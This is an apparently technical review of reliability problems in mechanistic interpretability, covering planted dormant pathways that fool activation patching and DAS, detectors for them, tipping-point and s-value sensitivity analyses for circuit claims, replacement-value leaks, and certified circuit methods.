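These examples show that the problem is possible, but in a real model nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason. In September 2026, Liu and Chen avoided this uncertainty by adding their own dormant pathways to language models. They chose a direction in the input to a later MLP layer and recorded the highest value along it on any benchmark prompt. They then added a unit that activates only above that maximum plus a small margin. The unit is inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the model behaves as before on them, but a patch that pushes the state far enough along the direction activates it. A push one standard deviation beyond the unit's threshold changes the logit difference by about 3.

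Each modified model had 24 of these units, and Liu and Chen varied how the units acted on the rest of the model.

| Type of pathway | What the planted units do | How it shows in later neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Write directly to the output | Units that are normally off switch on |
| Hijack | Drive one existing neuron | That neuron leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | Drive 64 existing neurons | Single neurons leave their range |
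| In-range | Drive 128 existing neurons, each held within its natural range | Only the combination is unnatural |

Liu and Chen tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the agreement task, a model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream, including whole-activation patches, average-difference patches of varying strength and several kinds of DAS. They scored each intervention with the planted pathways on and off. They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it succeeded with the pathways on but failed with them off.

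### Distance from natural states

Researchers have usually looked for problems at the patched site, by measuring how far the patched state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried several measures, including the distance to the nearest natural state and local PCA, which fits a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural states and measures the distance to that surface. A third, the Mahalanobis distance, scales each direction by how much natural states vary along it, so a small step in a direction where they hardly vary counts as a large one.

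They compared these with the clamping test described earlier, which limits later MLP neurons to their natural ranges. In a variant, they first moved each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations.

The table gives the AUROC (called AUC earlier), which here is the probability that a wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a genuine one. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

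| Detector | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Surface fit, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. A score below 0.5 means that wrong-mechanism successes tend to be closer to natural states than genuine successes are, so a researcher who discarded the most distant patches would discard more genuine successes than wrong-mechanism ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

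Distance is more useful for finding, among all interventions including the failures, those in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference. Local PCA scored 0.53 to 0.84 on this task. But researchers publish the successful interventions, not the failed ones, as evidence about a mechanism.

The clamping test's high scores on the first three types of pathway are weaker evidence than they seem. For silent pathways, clamping switches off the planted units, which is nearly Liu and Chen's definition of a wrong-mechanism success. They describe these three types as a sanity check and the in-range type as the informative one. On the in-range type, clamping alone scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Adding the surface fit raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85, except for Qwen on the gender task, where the combined test scored 0.48. In GPT-2 small, both versions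 did well on the agreement task but scored close to chance on the gender task. Nobody yet has a reliable test for a pathway that consists only of an unusual combination of ordinary activations.

The test can also miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other tokens, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last token. Self-repair after the clamping can distort the result. The exact figures are also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on a different graphics card, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and one detector's AUROC dropped by 0.21. They therefore report only averages over many experiments.

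### Trained directions find the shortcut

DAS searches for directions that change the output, so it can find a dormant pathway that an ordinary patch would activate only by accident. Liu and Chen trained DAS directions in models that already contained planted pathways, then counted the successes in which these pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference. The table gives the range over the silent, hijack and distributed types.

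| Model | DAS, gender | DAS, agreement | Restricted DAS, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | almost 100% |

On the gender task, DAS mostly did not use the model's own mechanism. On the agreement task, GPT-2 small has a strong natural signal and DAS usually found it, but in the bigger models a larger share of DAS's successes used the planted pathways. DAS used in-range pathways much less often, in 6% to 25% of its successes on the gender task.

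Liu and Chen deliberately cut restricted DAS off from most of the genuine signal. They barred it from the 32 directions in which natural states vary most and from the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model, so it should have failed. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the model stores gender in a second place.

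These results also weaken a recommendation by Makelov and colleagues to run DAS on the residual stream. They reason that the output of all earlier components must pass through it, so none can bypass the patch. That protects against the problem they found in MLP layers. But Liu and Chen intervened only on the residual stream, and DAS still pushed it into states that activated units later in the model.

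Making a patch stronger than a normal swap is risky even without training on the pathways. Liu and Chen applied DAS directions from the unmodified models at 0.2 to 4 times the strength of a normal swap. In the two Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the successes on the gender task then came mostly from the easily visible planted pathways. Grant and colleagues mention published experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

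However, Liu and Chen designed their pathways to be easy to trigger. Their experiments show that DAS will exploit such a pathway if the model has one, but they don't measure how often real models have one.

### How common is it in unmodified models?

To find out, Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the original models, adding the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted a successful intervention as suspicious if clamping removed more than the model's typical logit difference on natural prompts. For whole-activation patches, average-difference patches and ordinary DAS, no model had more than 0.8% suspicious successes on any task, and Qwen2.5-7B had none.

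Restricted DAS gave more mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, when Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the original DAS direction, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes was suspicious, probably because the genuine signal extends over more directions than the ones they excluded, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On agreement, 49 of 154 restricted successes were suspicious when Liu and Chen barred one direction of greatest variation, and 47 of 155 when they barred four, about 30% each time. On gender, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 were suspicious. All the suspicious successes came from patches at the last token and involved neurons that are active in normal use but were outside their natural range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because they can't confirm that the mechanism was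 wrong without planted pathways. Restricted DAS also succeeded on only about 6% of the agreement examples, so the 30% is a share of a small number of successes.

The 0.8% figure is reassuring only if the check can detect wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen tested this with a positive control, applying the same threshold to such successes in the models with planted pathways. The check caught 80% to 94% of them when single neurons left their range. For pathways of this kind, a measured rate of 0.8% would therefore mean a true rate of at most about 1% (0.8% / 0.8).

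The threshold caught at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes through in-range pathways, and none in four of the eight combinations of model and task. We would therefore expect a low count in the unmodified models whether in-range pathways are rare or common. The check gives good evidence against pathways that drive single MLP neurons to unnatural values, but almost none against pathways that use unnatural combinations of in-range values.

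The threshold is also lenient for a sensitivity analysis. An intervention counts as suspicious only if clamping removes more than a typical logit difference. But in the earlier tipping-point example, undeserved credit of 15% of the total effect was enough to overturn the claim. A researcher with a claim like that would need to know how many interventions lose at least 15% under clamping, which could be far more than 0.8%.

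### Remedies

Grant and colleagues train DAS to keep its patched states natural by penalizing the distance between a patched state and the average of natural states that should encode the same values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the success rate. In a small artificial task, directions trained with a version of this penalty also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty acts at the patched site, and Liu and Chen's results show that a state can be close to natural ones there and still activate the wrong pathway. Grant and colleagues also say that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

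Liu and Chen apply their penalty further downstream, to MLP activations that are unusual for the intended answer. In GPT-2 small, on the gender task, it cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on the easily visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so a natural pathway was available and DAS used it. With restricted DAS, the penalty made successes rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen have tested the penalty only on GPT-2 small. It also relies on recognising unusual downstream activity. Ordinary DAS didn't use in-range pathways on the gender task even without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty would help against them.

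The *reward-lens* library (Nadaf, 2026), which is for studying the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, already includes a simpler safeguard. Its patching tool measures the Mahalanobis distance between each patched activation and those from clean data, and flags patches beyond a threshold. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large.

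The second step does fix one known weakness. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set the Mahalanobis threshold low enough to catch 90% of the pernicious cases, but that threshold also flagged 99.6% of the cases in which the divergence did not affect the output because later layers did not use it. Nadaf's rule would correctly label those cases harmless.

But the effect size can't separate genuine from wrong-mechanism successes, because both have large effects, so the verdict depends on the distance alone. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance was of some use in GPT-2 small, where it scored 0.60 to 0.82. In Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.28 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing and usually worse. Changing the threshold can't fix a score that ranks the cases in the wrong order. The rule would pass a wrong-mechanism success that stays close to natural states, and would classify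 a genuine one as pernicious if it required a large move. A small effect also doesn't prove that a patch is harmless, since the patch may matter in another context.

Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation, but it seems to offer less than that for trained directions. The library's patching tool swaps whole activations between real inputs, which is probably safer, since Liu and Chen found no suspicious successes among such patches in unmodified models. But they didn't test reward models, and their check would have missed in-range pathways there too. A flag from *reward-lens* is a reason to look at what the patch does downstream, but the absence of a flag shouldn't increase confidence in a claim about the mechanism.

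## How far can the prompts or replacement values shift before a circuit claim fails?

Even a patch that keeps the model in a natural state shows only what happens on the prompts tested, and researchers nearly always report the result as an average over those prompts. Changing the mix of prompts changes the average, which can make a claim false even if the model stays the same.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two cases in which an average misled its author. In one, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the IOI task across the whole dataset but turned out to be involved only in BABA prompts, where the repeated name comes first. The other IOI prompts, including the standard Mary and John example, have ABBA order, where the right answer comes first.

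Suppose that ablating the feature lowers the logit difference by 0.6 on BABA prompts and has no effect on ABBA prompts. On an even mix, the claim that the feature matters for IOI is false for half of the prompts, but the average drop of 0.3 logits seems to support it.

The other case concerned steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect grew smoothly with steering strength, but the vector pushed the answer in the opposite direction on a sizeable share of the questions.

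The note recommends reporting the variance across prompts alongside the mean. A large variance doesn't show which prompts behave differently, though, and the note warns that trying one grouping after another until one shows a difference looks like p-hacking. Researchers can guard against this by searching for a subgroup in half the prompts and testing it on the other half.

### How large a failing subgroup would have to be

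Suppose that a circuit has a mean faithfulness of m on the tested prompts and that a claim requires at least τ. Suppose also that there is another kind of prompt on which the circuit scores only f. If this kind makes up a share p of the prompts in actual use, the average there is (1 − p)m + pf. Setting this equal to τ gives the tipping point:

p = (m − τ) / (m − f)

With m = 0.9, τ = 0.8 and f = 0.2, p is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, so the claim fails once one prompt in seven is of the failing kind.

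The formula treats m as the score of all the other prompts. If 5% of the tested prompts were already of the failing kind, the others must score about 0.94, and the claim fails when the failing kind reaches about 19% of the total.

Economists use the same reasoning for policies that help some people and harm others. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) starts with a two-group example and solves for the mix of groups that makes the average effect zero, which is the formula above with τ = 0. It then extends the method to many characteristics and applies it to an Oregon experiment that offered health insurance to low-income people by lottery.

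Circuits have a complication that most policies don't, because faithfulness is a ratio. Researchers who divide the circuit's average effect by the full model's average effect give less weight to prompts on which the model itself shows only a small effect. If the total effect is T on the ordinary prompts and T_f on the failing ones, the tipping point becomes

p / (1 − p) = (m − τ)T / ((τ − f)T_f)

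If the scores stay the same but the total effect is half as large on the failing prompts, p rises from 14% to 25%. So a claim can still hold with a larger failing subgroup if the model shows the behaviour only weakly on those prompts.

### The smallest shift that overturns a claim

The mixture formula requires a guess about how badly the circuit performs on the failing prompts. Some statistical measures avoid this guess by calculating the smallest reweighting of the tested data that would overturn a result. No published study appears to have applied these measures to a circuit claim, so the circuit examples here combine published formulas with invented scores.

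The usual measure of a reweighting's size is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a prompt has probability pᵢ in the original set and qᵢ in the shifted set, then

KL = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero if the two sets are the same.

Suppose that a circuit gives the full model's answer on 95% of 1,000 prompts, and the claim is that it does so on at least 90%. The claim reaches its limit when the failure rate rises from 5% to 10%. The smallest shift that does this doubles the weight of every failing prompt and reduces the weight of every other prompt by about 5%:

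KL = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.021 nats

This shift is small enough that someone who knew which prompts fail would need to see about 145 prompts from the new mix, on average, before the evidence favored a change by 20 to 1.

Most scores aren't simply pass or fail. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, use a general formula. Let R be the error on each prompt and y the average error at which the claim fails. The smallest shift that reaches y is

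KL = max over λ of [λy − ln E(e^(λR))]

where E is the average over the tested prompts. The worst-case shift multiplies each prompt's weight by e^(λR) and then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so the prompts with the largest errors gain the most. In the pass-or-fail example λ is about 0.75, and the formula again gives 0.021 nats. A computer only has to search over the single number λ, so the calculation is trivial once the per-prompt scores exist.

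If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (m − τ)² / (2σ²). With m = 0.9 and τ = 0.8, the smallest shift that makes the claim fail is 0.125 nats if σ is 0.2, but only 0.02 nats if σ is 0.5. The shift needed can therefore differ by a factor of about six between two circuits with the same average faithfulness.

Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the argument about smoking and lung cancer. The approach lets an analyst choose an acceptable loss of performance instead of guessing in advance how far conditions will shift. They also prove that for scores with long tails, the estimate gets less reliable as the threshold moves away from the average, because it then depends on rare, extreme scores.

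Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1 by taking s = e^(−KL). A value near 1 means that a tiny shift can overturn the finding, and 0 means that no reweighting of the data can. The example above has an s-value of 0.98. They suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a warning, but say the threshold should depend on how much shift people expect. The 0.6 threshold is demanding for circuits, because a claim with a measured failure rate of 5% would avoid the warning only if it tolerated failure rates of up to about 38%.

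Part of the reason is that the worst case lets every failing prompt become more common at once, which may be unrealistic. Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore also define s-values for shifts in only one variable. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts use a template on which the circuit never fails, and the other half use one on which it fails 10% of the time. If only the mix of templates can change, the failure rate reaches 10% only when every prompt uses the worse template. That shift is 0.69 nats, which gives an s-value of 0.5, so the same claim no longer triggers the warning.

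However, none of these calculations covers untested kinds of prompts, because a shift that introduces them has infinite KL divergence. If every tested prompt passes, no reweighting can make the claim fail, so the s-value is 0 whether the researchers used one template or a thousand.

An example in *The s-value* shows that a perfect stability score can be misleading. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small datasets that statisticians use in teaching because their regression lines are almost identical. Their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, where 0 means perfectly stable. In the last dataset, ten of the eleven points have the same horizontal position, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. The s-value is 0 because no reweighting brings that slope to zero, but without the eleventh point there would be no slope to estimate.

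### Dropping data and comparing populations

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, test for this kind of dependence by finding the smallest share of the data whose removal would overturn a result. In a study of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profits was positive or negative. Trying every subset is impractical. With 400 data points and one second per analysis, checking every way to remove four would take more than 33 years. So they estimate how much each data point influences the result and remove the most influential ones first.

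For a plain average over prompts, the researcher can compute the worst case exactly by dropping the best-scoring prompts. In the example with a 5% failure rate, the failure rate reaches 10% only after dropping 500 of the 950 prompts that passed. The claim is therefore sensitive to a small reweighting but robust to dropping prompts. Reweighting can directly double the weight on the rare failures, whereas dropping prompts can only make failures more common by removing many successes.

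Broderick and colleagues trace the sensitivity to the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data. The sensitivity doesn't disappear in large samples, so a result with a narrow confidence interval can still be sensitive.

A number such as 0.021 nats is also hard to interpret without a benchmark. Frank and Min (2007) proposed quantifying what it would take to invalidate a generalisation because debates otherwise tend to stall, with one side asserting that a result generalises and the other denying it. Devaux and Egami's software package *exr* does this for social science experiments by estimating, on a scale from 0 to 1, how different a population would have to be for the average effect to vanish. It compares the result with benchmarks of 0.14 for probability surveys and 0.57 for samples from Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

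In the package's example, a US job-training experiment scores 0.35, which counts as moderate, but the score falls to 0 after allowing for sampling error. The package also describes the population in which training would have no effect. People in that population average 23.0 years of age and 9.8 years of education, compared with 24.5 and 10.3 in the experiment.

Such a profile would be useful for circuits. A safety reviewer could judge whether users are likely to write longer prompts or put the names in a different order, but can't easily judge a shift of 0.021 nats. Known differences between prompt sets, such as the one between a test set and a sample of real conversations, could serve as benchmarks.

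### Circuits on reworded prompts

Realistic prompt changes are often large enough to affect a circuit claim. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter without changing the task. In one task, entity binding, the prompt lists several items and the box that holds each one, and the model must name the item in a particular box. Some of its variants differ only in which item the question is about, from the first in the list to the eighth.

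They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models (GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters) and tested it on other variants of the same task. A circuit transfers to another variant if it is as faithful on that variant as the circuit found there, allowing for noise. The table counts pairs of variants, with each model counted separately.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
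|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transfer in only 32% of the pairs. Entity binding supplies about three quarters of the pairs, so the 32% figure mostly reflects that task, but the IOI circuits transferred even less often. A circuit can fail to transfer by only a small margin, and when just one circuit in a pair transfers, it may include the other's mechanism.

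A circuit's faithfulness can fall sharply when the prompts change. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By the mixture formula, a claim that this circuit accounts for at least 80% of the behaviour would fail once roughly 20% of the questions concerned the eighth item.

Adding the failing prompts to the dataset before searching for a circuit doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, while a circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. But 15% of the mixed circuit's connections were shared only with the arithmetic circuit and 55% only with the entity-binding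 circuit. The search had combined two mechanisms, which the faithfulness scores didn't reveal. This doesn't affect a claim that the circuit accounts for a share of the behaviour on these prompts, but it would undermine a claim that the model handles them all the same way.

One proposal is to group prompts by which connections matter on each one, then search for a circuit in each group. It is only a hypothesis that the groups reflect different mechanisms. In a sensitivity analysis, they would be good candidates for the failing subgroup in the mixture formula, because finding them doesn't require labeling the prompts first.

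Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit searches to measure how much the circuit itself changes with the prompts. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
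|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Surprisingly, resampling the same data changes the circuits more than paraphrasing does. The paper suggests that sampling noise affects which connections the search selects, while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the paraphrasing average leaves out subject–verb agreement. Low overlap between circuits is also weak evidence that a claim has failed, since a network can have several circuits for the same task.

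In the paper's exact patching scores for GPT-2 small, the effect of a connection typically has a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. If the effects were normally distributed, a shift of 0.02 nats could reduce the average effect by 10%, but halving it would take 0.5 nats. A claim that a connection has a substantial effect can therefore withstand much larger shifts than a claim about the effect's exact size.

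### Extreme scores on single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) also finds that circuits depend on the template. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. In one case, patching a circuit found on one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs instead.

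They conclude that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This goes beyond their evidence, since Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. But it is a good reason not to assume that a tipping point calculated on a few templates applies to others.

Wu and colleagues are less concerned about extreme scores on single prompts, which can occur even when a circuit is faithful on average. The score on one prompt differed from its ideal value of 1 by as much as 20. They attribute such scores to the metric, because faithfulness is a ratio and can become very large when the full model's effect is close to zero. Suppose changing from the corrupted to the clean prompt raises the full model's score by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The ratio is 21, although the two differ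 by only 0.2. Across prompts, the most extreme ratios mostly occurred where the model's effect was tiny, while the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the model's effect was large.

These extreme scores may be weak evidence about the circuit, but they can distort a sensitivity analysis. If 100 prompts have an average ratio of 0.9 and one has a ratio of 21, dropping that prompt lowers the average to 0.70. The claim would seem to depend on a single prompt because that prompt's ratio has a denominator near zero. Averaging the effects before dividing, or stating the claim in logits, avoids this. The CircuitKIT library, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, marks a faithfulness score as invalid if the full model's clean and corrupted scores are almost equal.

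### Changing the replacement values

Even with the prompts fixed, a researcher must choose what replaces the ablated components. Resample ablation draws the replacements from a set of source prompts, so the same formulas apply. Each run pairs a test prompt with a source prompt, and the researcher can calculate how far the mix of pairs would have to shift before the claim fails. Zero and mean ablation each use a single fixed value, so there are no replacements to reweight. A claim that doesn't specify the replacement should therefore hold under every type of ablation that is equally consistent with it.

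Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend on the type of ablation. Seth and colleagues cite Miller's finding that changing the ablation type can even reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods. CircuitKIT therefore reports scores under several types of ablation.

The replacement values also influence which circuit a search finds. On the Greater-Than task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed only the replacement values, from means to activations from corrupted prompts. The new circuit had an overlap of 0.57 with the old one and almost the same error (0.20 instead of 0.19). Using a separate mean for each position in the prompt reduced the overlap to 0.30 and raised the error to 0.41.

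They also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of around 0.2. They recommend repeating the analysis over a range of amplitudes. The amplitude at which a claim first fails would then be a tipping point for the replacement.

A badly chosen replacement can also supply the answer. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows this in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the real fly's neurons. The model estimates the direction and speed of moving patterns. Its 604 connections, each between two cell types, are few enough to test one by one.

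Dhawan searched ten versions of the model for small sets of connections that could reproduce the full model's output on at least six of eight clips. With all other connections set to zero, no search succeeded within 60 connections. When each of the other connections instead carried its own signal averaged over time in the clip being tested, 16 of 20 searches succeeded, with a median of 4.5 connections.

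Only 3 of these 16 "circuits" contain a path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The other 13 can't transmit information about the clip, so they can't be computing the pattern's direction. That information comes from the replacement values, which are average signals that differ from clip to clip.

The leak does much less damage when only one connection is replaced. Dhawan compared these averages with averages from other clips that showed different directions of motion. For each of two behaviours, about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same under both replacements. But a circuit search replaces nearly all 604 connections at once, and the replaced connections together can supply the whole answer. A replacement that seems safe in single patches can therefore invalidate a faithfulness test.

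Using averages from other clips removes this leak, but the results still depend on the replacement. On average, only five to seven connections were in the top 20 under all three remaining types: zero, averages from other clips, and signals from a different behaviour. Gradient-based estimates also depend on the replacement. Estimates designed for zero ablation had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the effects measured using averages from other clips, compared with 0.87 for estimates designed for that replacement. Both identified the most important connections well. Mismatched estimates may therefore still identify the important components when their effect sizes are useless, but a tipping point depends on the effect sizes.

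Flyvis is far smaller than a language model and works differently, so these numbers don't apply to language models, but the leak could occur in them too. If a researcher averages a name mover head's output over prompts whose answer is always "Mary", the average contains "Mary", and a circuit without any name movers could score well on faithfulness. The ABC averages in the IOI study avoid this, but they preserve information about the sentence template, so the faithfulness score doesn't show whether the circuit can compute that information by itself.

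Checking for a path from input to output requires no extra runs of the model and would have exposed 13 of the 16 false circuits. It is less useful in a transformer, where the residual stream connects almost every component to both the input and the output. A better check for transformers is to run the model with every component ablated, using the same replacement values. If the model still scores the right answer above the wrong one, the replacement values are producing that result.

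## What do certified circuits guarantee?

A tipping point is the size of violation that would overturn a claim, but someone still has to judge whether a violation that large exists. A proof could remove part of that judgement by ruling out every violation up to a stated size, including ones nobody thought to test. Several guarantees of roughly this kind exist for circuits and patching results, and they differ mainly in what they allow to vary.

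### Every input near a tested one

The most literal proofs come from neural network verification. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden kind of output. It calculates limits on the values that the units can take. If these limits are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases. It either proves that no allowed input produces the forbidden output, finds an input that does, or runs out of time.

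Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits in image networks. For their input guarantee, they set everything outside the circuit to zero and let every pixel of the image change by up to a radius ε. The guarantee is that, for all of these images, the circuit's logit for the correct class stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's, a claim that testing a finite number of images could not establish.

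A verifier checks one network at a time, but this claim compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single "Siamese" network:

1. Both halves receive the same image.
2. The units outside the circuit are held at zero in the copy.
3. The verifier looks for an allowed image on which the two logits differ by more than δ.

The circuit search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, working backward from the output. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the bound still holds.

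The patching guarantee fixes the circuit's input image and varies the values that replace activations outside the circuit. These values come from running the full model on any image within the allowed radius of the original. The guarantee covers every set of replacement values that those images can produce, while zero and mean patching each test only one set.

To compare the methods, Hadad and colleagues also used zero and mean patching to search for circuits, then checked whether those circuits satisfied the patching guarantee.

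| Network | Zero-patched circuits that pass | Mean-patched circuits that pass | Average size of verified circuits | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 neurons | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 filters | 48 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 filters | 90 minutes |
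| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 filters | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits all pass because the search accepts only circuits that do. Roughly half of the ordinary circuits fail under some of the activations that slightly altered images produce, so agreement under one replacement is poor evidence of agreement under similar ones. These percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out, which were 31% of the total for CIFAR-10 and at most 12% for the others.

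A proof can also be too weak to be useful. When the allowed gap was only 0.1 logits, the verified CIFAR-10 circuits kept 91% of the filters, which hardly narrows down the mechanism. For the input guarantee on the same network, Hadad and colleagues allowed a gap of 2 logits, and the circuits shrank to about 19 filters. But a claim with a margin of 0.6 logits, as in the earlier tipping-point example, could fail even if the circuit stays within 2 logits. This tolerance also applies only to the correct class's logit, so a circuit can satisfy it and still choose another class.

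### What a complete proof can miss

The largest of these networks has 72 filters, so scale is the obvious limitation. But even a proof that covered every possible input could leave out a pathway. The earlier two-node network shows why, and we can check it by hand because its only inputs are 0 and 1. Its output is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. One candidate circuit contains only A.

If both nodes copy the input, this circuit satisfies the input guarantee, just as it passed the earlier faithfulness test. But it fails the patching guarantee because of B. The output is wrong when the circuit runs on 0 and B takes its value from a run on 1.

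Now suppose that B is a dormant backup that copies the input only when A is 0. In the intact network, B is 0 on both inputs, so no run provides any other value to patch in. The circuit containing only A then satisfies both guarantees on every possible input, and B goes unnoticed. The patching guarantee covers all the outside activations that the intact network produces, but B becomes active only in a state that the intact network never reaches.

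Hadad and colleagues also define a blocking set, a set of components that every faithful circuit must include at least part of. A blocking set doesn't establish that no other mechanism can produce the behaviour. It shows that some replacement makes the remaining circuit disagree with the model, but the behaviour may continue under the replacement a developer uses. In the network with the dormant backup, A by itself is a blocking set under the patching guarantee, because a circuit containing only B gives the wrong output when it is run on 0 with A's value from a run on 1. But if the developer disables A by setting it to 0, B takes over and the behaviour continues.

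The strongest results about the smallest possible circuit also require that any mixture of activations from different allowed inputs be a state that some allowed input produces. Grant and colleagues' disc doesn't meet this condition, and real networks probably don't meet it exactly either. The proofs that a circuit agrees with the model don't depend on it.

### Changes to the discovery dataset

*Certified Circuits* protects against a different problem, that a search might have returned another circuit if the researcher had picked slightly different examples. The method works with any search algorithm:

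1. Make 1,000 copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability p.
2. Search for a circuit in each copy.
3. Count the share of copies in which the search selected each component.
4. Keep a component if its share is reliably above a threshold τ, reject it if the share is reliably below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes r examples. A random copy omits all of them with probability pʳ, and in that case the change makes no difference. The changes can therefore shift a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, so the largest number of changes is

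r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

The paper's main experiments on images use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 images.

This argument proves only that the majority vote on each component can't flip. The paper's theorem is stronger: it states that components the method has kept or rejected stay that way after the changes. With the settings above, one changed image could lower a component's share from 0.96 to 0.56. Most copies would still include the component, but it would drop out of the circuit because its share would be below τ.

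The radius is larger for GPT-2 small, at 8 to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. The upper end of this range is doubtful. Radii of 42 and above use p = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt in each copy and none in about 37% of copies. A component then can't reach even the lowest threshold in the experiments, 85%, unless the search also selects it from empty datasets. The radii of 8 and 9 for IOI are more meaningful because those copies keep about five prompts each.

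The paper also tests whether circuits found on ordinary ImageNet photographs work on other images. It finds a separate circuit for each object class and measures how often the circuit recognises images of that class. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes for ResNet-101, an image classifier.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
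| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
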